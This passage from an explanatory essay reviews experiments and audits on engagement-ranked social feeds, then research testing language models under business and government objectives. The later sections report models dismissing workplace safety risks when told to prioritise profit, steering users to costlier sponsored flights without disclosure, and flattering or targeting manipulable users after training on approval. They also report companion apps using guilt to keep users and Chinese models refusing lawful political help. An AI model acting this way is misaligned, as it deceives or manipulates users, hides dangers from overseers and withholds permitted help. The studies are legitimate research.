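The third feed on Bluesky also used an algorithm, but it gave less weight to the accounts that post most often and most extremely. People who used it saw less outrage and toxic content than those on the engagement feed, and after the election they said they enjoyed Bluesky more. According to Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026), hardly anyone in the study engaged with the toxic posts. Engagement-based ranking counts the reactions of a small group of users and shows the posts to everyone else.

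Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, tested how much hostile political posts on X affect polarisation, also without the company's help. Their 1,256 participants installed a browser extension that intercepted the "For You" feed and sent it to a language model. The model checked each political post for eight kinds of hostile or antidemocratic content, such as animosity towards the other party, support for political violence and opposition to working with the other side. Posts containing at least four of these kinds counted as hostile and made up about a tenth of what participants saw.

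After three days without changes, the extension spent a week pushing hostile posts far down the feed for one group and adding about 11 a day for another. Each group had its own control group. Participants then rated how warmly they felt towards people in the other party, on a scale from 0 to 100. The average rose by 2.1 points in the group that saw fewer hostile posts and fell by 2.5 in the group that saw more. Piccardi and colleagues compare this to about three years of the long-run rise in American polarisation. Both estimates are imprecise, and an effect close to zero would also fit the data. In short surveys inside the feed, people who got fewer hostile posts reported being about 5 points less angry (also out of 100) and nearly 4 points less sad. A survey the day after the trial found no lasting effect on mood.

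Gauthier and colleagues found no change in feelings about the parties, but they compared X's algorithm with no algorithm, which altered users' exposure to hostile content only incidentally. Piccardi's group targeted the posts most likely to cause bad feeling. Their result shows that such posts harm relations between the parties, but not that X's ranking promotes them. Hostile posts in their sample got no more engagement than milder political ones, although political posts overall got more than non-political ones.

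*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) was the longest of these trials, running for six months from September 2024 to February 2025. It used a browser extension to change what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X. A control group kept the normal feeds, and the others got one of five alternatives. One moved up posts that showed compassion, curiosity or reasoning, and another inserted news from 95 credible outlets. Across the five, the alternative feeds narrowed the gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and towards the other by about 1.5 degrees. They lowered the combined polarisation index by 0.03 standard deviations. This effect is tiny, but the extension only worked on desktop computers, and most people scroll on their phones.

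Taking hostility out of feeds seems to have little effect on how long people use these platforms. Piccardi and colleagues found no detectable difference in time spent on X. In the six-month trial, daily use fell by about 22 seconds on Facebook and 12 on Reddit, and rose by about 19 seconds on X. By contrast, replacing the algorithm with chronological order in 2020 substantially reduced time on Facebook and Instagram. Companies therefore have a strong commercial reason to rank posts by algorithm, but apparently a weak one to rank hostile posts highly. Even 22 seconds may matter to a platform with billions of users, but it seems a company could fix at least some of the harm with little loss of viewing time.

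However, people on the alternative feeds reported a slightly worse experience than the control group. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* suggests this may be because the team had little chance to test the designs on users first, or because reading more news about the other side is "kind of a downer". On Bluesky, by contrast, people enjoyed the less hostile feed more. Making politics calmer is therefore a separate goal from pleasing users, and achieving it can make a feed somewhat less enjoyable.

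### A bedtime reminder that kept people up

In the experiment that Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, analysed, the company itself was trying to get people to use its product less, or at least less at night. One of China's largest short-video platforms, with more than 400 million daily users, asked 28 celebrities to record friendly clips telling viewers that it was late and time to go to sleep. For about a week in spring 2022, it promoted these clips to a randomly chosen 10% of its users between 1 and 5 a.m. It did this by adding a fixed bonus to their ranking score:

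score = usual score + bonus

The bonus disappeared as soon as a user had received one reminder.

Late-night use in this group was 14.75% higher than in the control group, and total use was 2.18% higher. Only about 18% of the group received a reminder, because many weren't on the app at that hour or had other videos that scored higher. Luo and colleagues estimate that late-night use nearly doubled among people who received a reminder because of the bonus. Eight weeks after the campaign, the group's late-night use was still 3.6% higher.

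Their explanation is that the reminder gave the recommender system new data about users. A system that rarely shows someone celebrity videos gets little evidence about whether they would watch them, so it keeps not showing them. During the campaign, people watched the clips, and the system used their reactions to change what it recommended afterwards. In the following eight weeks, games, anime and sports took up a larger share of these users' feeds, while books, cars and current affairs took up less. People also became more likely to watch what the system recommended. Their viewing of live streams, which the campaign's ranking change didn't apply to, stayed the same, so the increase probably didn't come just from liking the app more.

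Luo and colleagues could see what the system recommended but not how it updated, so their explanation is an inference. They also can't fully exclude the possibility that the clips worked as advertisements for the platform. Their theory predicts larger changes for people whose taste for celebrities the system hadn't yet learned. The estimates lean that way, but the differences between groups are small enough that they could be due to chance. The overall effect is surprisingly large for a change to at most one of the roughly 400 videos a user gets each day. The experiment was randomised, however, so the finding that use increased doesn't depend on the explanation being right.

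A company can therefore keep people awake while sincerely trying to send them to bed. Its income from advertising, live-stream gifts and online shopping depends on use, so it has no financial reason to reverse the effect once it notices. It is then in the same position as Korinek and Balwit's Mark once he knows of the harm. Luo and colleagues suggest that platforms could run such campaigns on purpose to discover users' hidden tastes, though they admit that this is in tension with the aim of protecting users.

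### Whether users are worse off

People who watched for an extra half-hour at three in the morning may have been worse off, or they may have enjoyed it. The recommendations had become a better match for what people would watch. In Kleinberg and colleagues' terms, the videos may have gained in value or only in moreishness, the pull to keep watching. Finding out which would require asking people the next day how they slept and whether they regretted staying up. Luo and colleagues had no such survey, and they leave the effect on users' welfare open.

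Some trials also asked about well-being, but neither Gauthier and colleagues nor Stray and colleagues detected any effect on it. This counts against the idea that an ordinary adult's feed does large and rapid damage, but it doesn't rule out a small amount. A rough calculation from the figures for switching on X's algorithm suggests that well-being could have fallen by up to a tenth of a standard deviation, or risen slightly, without the trial detecting it. A small average effect can also hide a few people who are badly affected. However, the extra engagement brought no visible gain in life satisfaction, and *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content* reports that users did not prefer the political tweets that Twitter's algorithm picked for them.

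The political results are harder to describe as harm to the user. Someone who comes to worry more about inflation, or less about Ukraine, is not worse off for that reason alone. Newspapers and friends also change people's minds, and the new opinion may be better informed than the old one. To call the change a harm, a critic would have to show that the posts were misleading, or that people would object if they knew how the feed had influenced them. The trial tested neither, though the second is plausible because many users of X may not know which way its feed leans, whereas newspaper readers generally know their paper's leaning.

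If a feed changes how its users vote, it affects everyone in the country, and Ukrainians, whether or not they use X. A survey of users can't measure those effects. Trials that assign individual users to different feeds also leave the rest of the platform unchanged. If everyone's feed rewarded calmer posts, politicians and journalists would presumably write more of them, so Stray's team expects a larger effect if a platform adopted its changes for all users. The trials may therefore understate how much feeds improve or harm public debate.

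### Why secret state systems have no such trials

Researchers could run these experiments because feeds are unusually easy to alter. X had a public setting that changed the algorithm. A browser extension can reorder posts on a participant's own screen, and Bluesky lets anyone build a feed. Participants could also consent to the experiments and withdraw from them.

No equivalent experiment exists for a secret watchlist or a hidden risk score. Only the agency can decide whom the system covers, and it has reasons to keep that secret, since a suspect who learns of the surveillance may change his behaviour. Asking people for consent would reveal the secret, and few ethics committees would let researchers expose them to a possible police stop or a frozen benefit without it. The most serious harms, such as a wrongful arrest, are also rare and can take years to be discovered, so even a willing agency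 would need a very large trial.

Surveillance may also affect people in the control group, if Foucault was right that people who think they might be watched police themselves. Suppose an agency secretly monitored a random half of a city's activists, and all of them suspected it. Both halves might stop going to protests, and a comparison between them would then show no effect. An experimenter would have to randomise whole cities instead of individuals, or vary how much the public knows, and neither is possible with a programme that the agency doesn't officially acknowledge.

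These obstacles are smaller for surveillance that the public knows about. Police who already put up signs beside their camera vans could choose the days and locations at random, then publish the arrests, wrongful stops and reported crimes for places with and without a van. That would be better evidence than the story of the concert with no stolen phones. We would still learn little about intelligence databases, where outsiders often don't know which people the system covers, let alone what would have happened to them without it.

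## Audits that compare feeds with what users say they want

Auditors ask users whether they wanted the posts a feed gave them, because a change in users' behaviour doesn't show this. They record the posts that an algorithm picks for someone, collect a second set as a baseline, and question the same person about both. The baseline is usually the chronological feed, because it comes only from accounts the person chose to follow. Someone's algorithmic feed may be full of angry posts simply because she follows angry people, in which case her chronological feed will be just as angry. If the chronological feed is calmer, the algorithm has added some of the anger.

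That comparison alone can't show that the algorithm is serving her badly. She may prefer the angriest posts from the accounts she follows and have no way to ask for them except by clicking. So the researchers also need her opinion of the posts.

### Political tweets that users didn't want

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content* reports an audit of Twitter that Smitha Milli and colleagues ran in February 2023. The 806 US participants installed a browser extension that covered the page while it collected the first ten tweets from their algorithmic feed. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from the accounts each person followed.

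Participants then answered questions about each of these tweets, which were shown in random order. They rated the emotions the tweet's author expressed and the emotions they felt themselves, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. If a tweet was political, they also judged how partisan it was, whether it attacked the other side, and whether it made them feel better or worse about each side. The table shows how much the algorithm's tweets differed from the chronological ones, in standard deviations.

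| Measure | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like it | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The political tweets the algorithm selected were also more partisan and more hostile to the other side, by 0.24 standard deviations each. After reading them, people felt worse about the other side (by 0.17) and slightly better about their own (by 0.08). Readers reported a little more happiness as well as more anger, sadness and anxiety. The algorithm therefore seems to have favoured tweets that provoke strong feelings in general, and anger much more than the others.

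The last row of the table matters most for misaligned deployment. Across all tweets, people preferred the algorithm's choices, so the audit doesn't support the idea that users dislike algorithmic feeds. But the preference was tiny, even though Twitter's own experiments had shown that the algorithm kept people on the platform longer. For political tweets, people preferred the chronological selection.

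Readers can misjudge an author's mood, so GPT-4, a language model, also labeled the tweets, with similar results. A bigger worry is that the sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's American users as a whole. Democrats made up 56% of it, compared with 43% in a large 2020 election survey. People also gave their reactions right after each tweet, and dislike of the other party may fade within hours. The 2020 trial on Facebook and Instagram found no lasting change in such feelings.

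The later experiment on X found that people follow accounts the algorithm has shown them, so the chronological feed used as the baseline already reflects some of the algorithm's influence. The audit may therefore understate how much the algorithm changes what people see.

### Posts at odds with users' values

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared feeds with users' values, which are more stable than their opinions of twenty tweets. Those opinions may depend on the day's news. The study used the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, which describes what people care about in terms of 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition, achievement and pleasure. In September and October 2024, 715 American users of X reported their values and installed an extension that collected both of their feeds. A language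 model trained on human judgements labelled the values each post expressed.

The researchers then used posts from accounts each person followed to work out which values made a post more likely to reach the "For You" feed. This gives two rankings of the 19 values for each user, one by how much they matter to her and one by how strongly the algorithm promotes them. The rank correlation between the two is 1 if the order is the same, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and 0 if they are unrelated.

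People's values correlated on average at 0.30 with the values in posts from accounts they followed, and at −0.15 with the values the algorithm promoted. So people had chosen accounts that suited them fairly well, but the algorithm picked posts from those accounts that suited them slightly worse than a random selection would have. The effect is weak, and the measurement excludes the posts X adds from accounts people don't follow.

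The correlation also differed a lot by party. It was −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans, and in a repeat of the study it was −0.20 for Democrats and +0.04 for Republicans. X's algorithm tended to promote posts that expressed obedience to rules, a secure society and tradition, and to demote posts that expressed caring, concern for all people and the protection of nature. Users who put caring first were therefore likely to get a feed that didn't suit them.

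Users didn't notice most of this mismatch. When asked which values they thought the algorithm promoted, they gave answers that correlated slightly with their own values (0.16 for Republicans and 0.03 for Democrats). People who don't notice a mismatch have little reason to complain or leave.

### The trouble with replies

Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are responsible. They recorded what participants did on X for a day. Likes and reposts correlated with how well a post fitted the participant's values (0.22 to 0.41). Replies barely did (0.06 for Republicans and −0.07 for Democrats), presumably because people often reply to argue. An algorithm that treats a reply as a sign of interest will show the user more posts to argue with, and she may reply to those as well.

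Replies made up only 6.8% of these actions, but under Twitter's 2023 weights each counted as much as 27 likes. Out of 1,000 actions, the 68 replies would be worth 1,836 likes, or about two-thirds of the total if each of the other 932 actions counted as one like. This estimate is rough, since reposts don't count the same as likes and X may have changed the weights by 2024, but it shows how a rare action could strongly influence what a feed shows.

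The evidence for this explanation is thin. It comes from 961 actions by 149 people, which would include only about 65 replies, and Epstein and colleagues say it still needs to be tested in an experiment. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), the university's own account of the study, goes further and reports that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. The study's figures don't support that, because people on X mostly liked or reposted things that suited them. If the explanation is right, the problem is how much weight the formula gave to the exceptions.

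### How X's ranking has changed

X has since rebuilt the system that both audits examined. Musk said that the algorithm had been "purely AI" since November 2025, according to Social Media Today. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* reports that the code X released in January 2026 uses a model based on Grok, the AI from Musk's company xAI, to predict engagement from a user's history, without the hand-made features that engineers used to supply. *X boosts the posts of users' mutuals* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that in July X began to favour posts by mutuals, people who follow each other.

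On August 13, X also published the working weights that Bekavac and Mayer had found missing from the 2025 code. Copying a post's link counted about 40 times as much as a like, according to *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026), an article on the Russian site SecurityLab. The weights keep changing. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Peter Mick uses an AI model to go through each release. In his reading of the December 2026 code, a like is worth 0.708 points and a reply between users who follow each other is worth 20 points, or about 28 likes. X has also begun to label posts that try to attract replies. According to X's description of the label, these posts get no points for predicted replies, though Mick couldn't confirm that this rule is active.

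If these changes work as described, X now gives less reward to at least some of the arguments that Epstein and colleagues worry about. The formula also takes some account of what users say they want. Mick puts the penalty for a predicted click on "not interested" at 55.72 points, so a 1% chance of that click cancels a 79% chance of a like. The 2023 formula also gave negative feedback a high weight, which Narayanan welcomed in his essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. But few people press the button, and the penalty evidently wasn't enough to close the gap between the feed and what users said they wanted, since Milli's participants were turning down the algorithm's political tweets at about the same time.

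In October 2026 Musk announced another change to X's algorithm. Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* describes it as a move away from relying mainly on likes, reposts and replies. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026) reports that X is developing models to better predict how long people will view a post and whether they will finish reading it. This could help, because people can reply angrily to a post without reading to the end. It could also make matters worse if passive behaviour such as lingering reflects impulse more than considered choice, as researchers cited by Milli and colleagues expect. Somebody would have to repeat the audits to find out, because the published weights multiply predictions from a model whose behaviour nobody can determine from the code.

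### Letting users set the weights

If engagement is a poor guide, a platform could let people say what they want and rank by that. Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, built such a system for X using the same 19 values. A language model scores each post from 0 to 6 on every value, the user gives each value a weight between −1 and 1, and the software sorts the posts by

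score = Σ (user's weight for each value × strength of that value in the post)

This formula has the same form as X's own, but it uses values instead of clicks, and the user sets the weights. If someone sets the weight for caring to 1 and the weight for wealth to −0.5, a post that scores 4 on caring and 2 on wealth gets 4 − 1 = 3 points.

In 2025 the team ran two experiments to test whether people could recognise a feed re-ranked by their values. In the first, 141 people saw two versions of their own feed side by side, one in X's order and one with posts expressing a value they had rated highly at the top. They identified the value-ranked feed 76% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing. In the second, 250 people set the weights themselves with sliders. Those who moved one slider recognised their feed 73% of the time, and those who moved several did so about 62% of the time.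 So the controls work, but people find it harder to recognise the effect of several changes at once. Neither experiment tested whether people were more satisfied with the new feed, or whether they would still use the sliders after a month.

Among the 47 people who could move all 19 sliders, the order of the new feeds had a correlation of only 0.06 with X's order. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues conclude that current algorithms don't reflect the values people want to see. The low correlation is weak evidence for that, because sorting the posts by length would probably also produce an order unrelated to X's. It shows that X doesn't sort by these values, which is unsurprising, but not that X works against them. The posts had also all passed through X's algorithm before the sliders reordered them.

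In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) had 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 build feeds by hand. To select them, the researchers gave people a minute to react to eight posts as they normally would, then asked them to divide ten coins among eight similar posts according to what they wanted in an ideal feed. Anyone who engaged with low-quality news but gave that kind of post at most one coin counted as having a gap between stated and revealed preferences. Of the 38 people who passed the other checks, 34 had such a gap. This test is easy to meet, since an even split would give each post only 1.25 coins.

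The 20 interview participants then arranged a feed from 15 real Facebook posts for one of three invented characters, such as a young conservative or a liberal activist. The researchers used characters because they wanted to know what people think a feed should be like, and feared that people asked about their own habits would give flattering answers. The participants put trustworthy sources near the top, and their feeds resembled a ranking by total engagement even less than randomly ordered feeds did. This is good evidence of what young people think a feed should contain, but much weaker evidence of what they would enjoy.

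### Whether to believe what people say

Economists have traditionally trusted what people do over what they say. People lose nothing by telling a researcher that they want more fact-checks and less gossip, and they may give the answer they think the researcher hopes for. Someone who asks for documentaries but watches reality television every night may be describing the person she would like to be. On this view, a feed based on her clicks would suit her better than one based on her answers, which would bore her.

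This objection has some force against the audits based on general values. A person can care deeply about nature and still use X only for football. In the slider experiment, the weights people chose for their feeds had an average correlation of only 0.39 with their answers to a questionnaire about their own values. So a feed that doesn't match someone's values may still be roughly the feed they want. Milli's team avoided this problem by asking about particular tweets.

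But the figures from Epstein and colleagues are also evidence that people's stated values are reflected in what they do. People followed accounts that fitted the values they claimed, and they liked and reposted posts that fitted them. Stated and revealed preferences agreed fairly well when people did something deliberate, such as choosing an account to follow, but diverged when they replied. This is roughly what the theory of impulsive use predicts. It suggests that a company wouldn't have to choose between clicks and surveys, and could improve its feed by being more careful about which clicks it counts.

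### Feeds that agree with their users

People may also ask for things that are bad for public debate. Milli and colleagues simulated a feed based on stated preferences by keeping the ten tweets each person most wanted to see out of the roughly twenty they had rated. The new selection was less angry, partisan and hostile than the algorithm's. Almost all the improvement came from removing tweets by the other political side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before.

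The simulation used a small pool of tweets, about half of which the engagement algorithm had picked. Readers might have welcomed polite tweets from their opponents if the pool had included more of them. When the software broke ties between equally wanted tweets by choosing the less hostile one, hostility fell sharply without any increase in one-sided content.

Participants in Kim and colleagues' study built feeds about as politically mixed as the engagement ranking. The researchers take this as a sign that stated preferences needn't lead to echo chambers. It is weak evidence against Milli's result, because the 15 posts were a deliberate mixture. The participants were also choosing for someone else, and people often think others should hear both sides. Epstein, who helped build a tool that re-ranks feeds by users' values, told Stanford HAI that such feeds could end up merely echoing personal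 tastes.

A feed can satisfy its users' stated wishes and still be misaligned, because it can fail people who are affected by it but don't use it. Such a feed would favour the user over society, in Gabriel and colleagues' terms. Ranking posts by survey answers instead of clicks would therefore deal with only part of the problem.

### What to compare a feed with

People in the industry also object that nobody has a good way to measure whether a recommender system is aligned with its users. Nearly everyone would prefer Netflix's or YouTube's recommendations to a random selection of videos, so in a basic sense these systems already serve their users. And if a subscription service gave people what they said they wanted and more of them cancelled, it would be odd to say it was now serving them better.

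The comparison with random videos sets a very low bar, though. A feed could pass it and still leave people worse off than if they had closed the app or used a slightly different ranking. The audits set a higher bar by using a chronological feed, which a platform could actually offer. But the result depends on the baseline. If Milli and colleagues had compared the algorithm's selection with random tweets from the whole of Twitter, users would almost certainly have strongly preferred the algorithm's, even for political tweets. If they had compared it with the ten tweets each person most wanted to see, it could at best have matched them. An audit can show that a better feed was possible, but it can't give an absolute measure of how misaligned a feed is, because there is no natural zero to measure from.

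The point about subscriptions is stronger, because subscribers regularly decide whether the service is worth its price. Most social media users never do, since advertisers pay for their feeds.

An audit also can't show what a company intended. The same gap would appear whether X's engineers mistook clicks for approval or knew what users disliked and showed it anyway. Some companies do try to find out what users want. Milli and colleagues describe a workshop at which 18 experts, with experience of seven large platforms, agreed that many platforms already predict how users would answer survey questions about posts, and that ranking partly by those predictions can make people more likely to come back. Where that is true, a company loses nothing by using the predictions. Where using them reduces viewing time, only the company's internal research and later decisions would show whether it knew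 its ranking harmed users and accepted that.

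## Tests of language models under business and government objectives

Outsiders can partly test how changing a company's goals would affect a language model, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. With a feed, they can only audit what it does under the company's existing goals. A business that builds a product on a language model writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that users normally don't see. Researchers can write their own system prompt, add a sentence about profit, and compare the model's answers with and without that sentence.

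Researchers can give a model an invented company's objective and see how its behavior changes. They can't do the same for a government, which influences models through laws and the media. To test for that influence, they take a finished model and change the question, for instance by moving a planned petition from Atlanta to Beijing. Most of the commercial experiments therefore give good evidence that the objective caused the behavior, but only for invented companies. The political tests examine real models but don't fully establish why they behave as they do.

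### One paragraph about profit

*The Profit Alignment Problem* (Eric So, 2026) tested eight models as assistants to the finance chief and board of a fictional maker of cleaning products. In each trial, the model read one company document that contained an ambiguous warning and a reassuring comment from an in-house expert. In one document, workplace accidents had risen from one to two to four over three quarters, but the safety coordinator noted that the board only had to be told once there were five. In another, near-accidents were concentrated on the third shift, which the plant's safety manager attributed to good reporting habits. In the last, a bathroom cleaning product's eye-irritation score was on the border between two hazard classes.

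Only one paragraph of the system prompt varied. A third of the trials left it out. In another third, it made profitability the model's main objective but also warned against both raising routine matters and missing serious ones. In the rest, it also stated the costs of each mistake. With 50 repetitions for each combination of model, document and prompt, there were 3,600 trials. A panel of three language models, one of which was also among the eight tested, judged whether each answer raised the concern or accepted the expert's reassurance.

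Adding the profit paragraph to the prompt increased risk-dismissing judgments by 6.8 percentage points and cut recommendations to alert the board from 74.4% to 60.5% of cases. When the prompt also listed the consequences of both mistakes, the increase was 5.4 points and models recommended alerting the board in 66.0% of cases. With either profit prompt, models also rated the same facts as less severe.

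Nearly all the models' written reasoning acknowledged the risk, with or without the profit paragraph. With the paragraph, the share that used money as a reason to dismiss the risk rose from 24.2% to 36.1%, and the share that used money as a reason to bring up the risk fell from 56.0% to 46.1%. The drop in board alerts is stronger evidence, because written reasoning is an unreliable guide to how a model reaches an answer.

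To test the objection that the models were only following instructions, So ran another 3,240 trials on four models with different objectives and without the warning about raising routine matters. A plain profit objective increased dismissals by 8.3 points, and growth and efficiency objectives each increased them by 9.7. A safety objective changed them by only 0.6 points, well within chance. The argument is that if the models were simply following the prompt, the safety objective should have made them more cautious.

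These results are inconclusive. The prompt already included company policies to report worrying safety trends to the board, so adding a safety objective may have had little effect. An objective of "reasonable diligence" also increased dismissals by 6.1 points, though that could be due to chance. The models may have been reacting to businesslike language in general as well as to profit.

The workers on the third shift are in danger whether the model misread its instructions or followed them, but the difference affects the remedy. The directors could fix the prompt or choose another model, but they have no reason to if they would rather not know about accidents.

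The effect also varied widely between models. Dismissals rose by 20.7 points for OpenAI's o4-mini and by more than 15 for xAI's Grok 3 Mini, but barely changed for Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Alibaba's Qwen3. A different set of eight models could therefore have given a much larger or smaller average. Several of the models tested were small, cheap ones that their developers have since replaced. In a small follow-up, the effect on o4-mini fell from about 20 points to 3 when it reasoned for longer, so stronger models may be less affected, but the experiment didn't test them.

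The scenarios were also simple, with a single document and no chance to ask questions. They were deliberately borderline, so accepting the expert's view wasn't always a mistake. When a danger was obvious, every model raised it. The effect still appeared in trials set in five other industries, where dismissals rose by 12 points on average.

### Selling the answer

Advertising gives a chatbot company a more direct reason to favour someone other than the user. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026 and had launched them in Britain, Brazil, Japan and elsewhere by August. The ads appear on the free and cheapest paid plans, and OpenAI chooses them partly by the topic of the conversation. In *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI promises that ads don't influence answers, and that it labels them and keeps them visually separate. The search-marketing firm SE Ranking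 tried 50,000 prompts and found ads on 25% to 30% of commercial queries, according to Kitson's *ChatGPT shows adverts for a quarter of commercial search queries* (2026).

A company could also let sponsors influence the answer itself. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how models respond to this in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*. They set up 23 models as travel assistants for a company with airline sponsors, using a system prompt that suggested but did not require favouring those airlines. Each model had to recommend either a sponsored flight or a similar unsponsored one at about half the price.

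Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive sponsored flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1 and 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus, which was among the lowest. On average, models recommended it to 64% of users who seemed well off and 49% of those who seemed poor. Models rarely lied about the flights, but they omitted information. GPT-5.1 failed to disclose the sponsorship in 89% of the cases where it brought up a sponsored flight that the user hadn't asked about, and Claude 4.5 Opus failed to do so in 98%.

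*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the tests on twelve models, ten of them open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run them. The open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time, but only 1.0% of the time when the user first asked for a neutral comparison table. For two OpenAI models, the same request reduced the rate from 53.0% to zero. Asking for a table is easy, but a user who doesn't suspect sponsorship has little reason to do it.

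In another test, researchers told a general assistant to promote payday lenders, and the user described being short of money. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o named a lender or suggested such a loan in all 200 trials. The researchers counted these replies with a keyword search, which would also count a reply advising against the loan. A check of 30 replies suggested that this was rare.

Small details of such tests can greatly change the results. In their first attempt, Maier and colleagues recorded models concealing sponsorship only 3% of the time, compared with about 96% in the original study. The grading model had read the other models' hidden reasoning, which contained the word "sponsoring", and counted that as telling the user.

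A persuasive chatbot can strongly influence which product people choose, and telling them about sponsorship may do little to protect them. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) reports an experiment in which people chose a product using a search page or a chatbot, and one in five products was sponsored. When people weren't told about the sponsorship, about 22% picked a sponsored product from the search page, close to chance, and 61.2% did when the chatbot actively promoted those products. Warning people beforehand and labelling the products lowered the chatbot's figure only to 55.5%, a drop that could be due to chance. The sponsored products were chosen at random, so they were probably no worse than the others, and the experiment doesn't show that buyers were harmed.

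These tests don't show that ChatGPT's answers favour advertisers, because the researchers wrote the sponsorship prompts, and OpenAI says it does not make ChatGPT favour them. The tests do suggest that if a company abandoned that promise, many models would follow a polite suggestion to favour sponsors. Advertising also helps pay for the free service. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026), an economic model of chatbot pricing, finds that a cap on ads makes the service less annoying but gives the company less reason to spend money on quality.

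### Learning to please

Companies can also train a model on its users' approval, which flattery easily wins. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered people, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive plans. It withdrew the update within days. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. Some testers had felt that something was slightly off, but users in a small trial liked the new version, and OpenAI released it. This is the company's own account of a single case, and the update made several changes at once.

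In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models on approval from simulated users. Even when only 2% of those users were open to manipulation, the models learned to recognise and manipulate them while behaving well with everyone else. An operator who checked a random sample of conversations could easily miss this. Because the users were language models, the experiment shows that this kind of training can produce targeted manipulation but doesn't measure how often it happens to real people.

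Companion apps, which offer an artificial friend or partner, earn more from users who stay. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas et al., 2025) examined 1,200 farewells on six popular apps. More than a third of the apps' replies used tactics to keep the user from leaving, such as guilt or hints about something they would miss. In experiments, such replies led to up to 14 times as much further engagement as an ordinary goodbye. People stayed out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment, much like the users in Kleinberg and colleagues' model who keep scrolling after they have had enough. The tactics also made people more inclined to quit the app, so they may not be profitable in the long run. The study can't show whether the companies designed these replies or the models learned them in training.

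Few studies test language models under business or government objectives. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), Strauss, Moure and colleagues surveyed generative AI papers published from 2020 to early 2025. Only 4% of the papers from five large AI companies dealt with high-stakes matters such as persuasion, misinformation and medical uses. They argue that companies have a financial reason to avoid research that might embarrass their products. The figure for six leading universities was only 6%, though, so profit can't be the whole explanation. Academics also lack the companies' records of real conversations.

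### China's content rules and how chatbots respond

China regulates what chatbots may say about politics. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) describes the main regulation, the Interim Measures of 2023. Article 4 requires generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and bans content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. Under Article 17, services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before launch. Article 21 provides for penalties under existing laws, including the Cybersecurity Law.

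The Cyberspace Administration of China, a regulator, checks how models answer sensitive questions. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* reports 611 registered services by November 2025.

To see how models behave under these rules, Pan and Xu asked nine of them 145 questions about Chinese politics, generally 100 times each. The questions covered protests, dissidents and other subjects that China has censored elsewhere. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused to answer 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused between 0% and 2.8% of the time.

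DeepSeek's answers were completely wrong about 22% of the time. The rate was 8% for BaiChuan and ChatGLM, within the 6% to 10% range of the non-Chinese models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist who worked on nuclear weapons technology. Models also make such mistakes because they lack information, so error rates are weaker evidence of censorship than refusals.

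Most of the models date from 2023, so the figures may not apply to their successors. However, researchers have found similar behaviour in newer tests and have investigated its cause further.

### Separating rules from data

A Chinese model might avoid politics because the law requires it, or because it learned from a Chinese internet that contains little critical writing after decades of censorship. Pan and Xu found that models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but the difference between Chinese and non-Chinese models was much larger. This counts against training text as the whole explanation, since the language of the question should then matter more than who built the model. The difference between Chinese and non-Chinese models shrank on 30 less sensitive questions about China, which suggests that Chinese models aren't just generally weaker or more cautious. ChatGLM refused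 least, possibly because the tested version came out before the 2023 rules took effect, but its academic origins could explain its openness equally well.

Liu, Yu and colleagues used a stricter comparison in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026). They wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and changed only the names of the cities and the government. The table shows the percentage of English requests that each group of four models refused outright.

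| Developers | Set in China | Set in a foreign democracy | Set in a fictional place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 86.1 | 24.0 | 28.5 |
| American | 22.9 | 0.0 | 0.3 |

General caution can't explain a 62-point gap between otherwise identical requests. Moonshot's Kimi, for example, gave detailed help with a petition in a Canadian city but referred the user to official channels for Chinese cities.

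Earlier research on Chinese social media found that censors often tolerate criticism of the government but remove posts that could bring people together to act. The Chinese models showed a similar pattern. They refused 24% of requests to express support for the government, but 54% of requests to organise people in support of it. They also refused 42% of requests to express opposition to the government and 66% of requests to organise people against it. A developer's wish to suppress criticism would not by itself explain the refusals to help organise support for the government.

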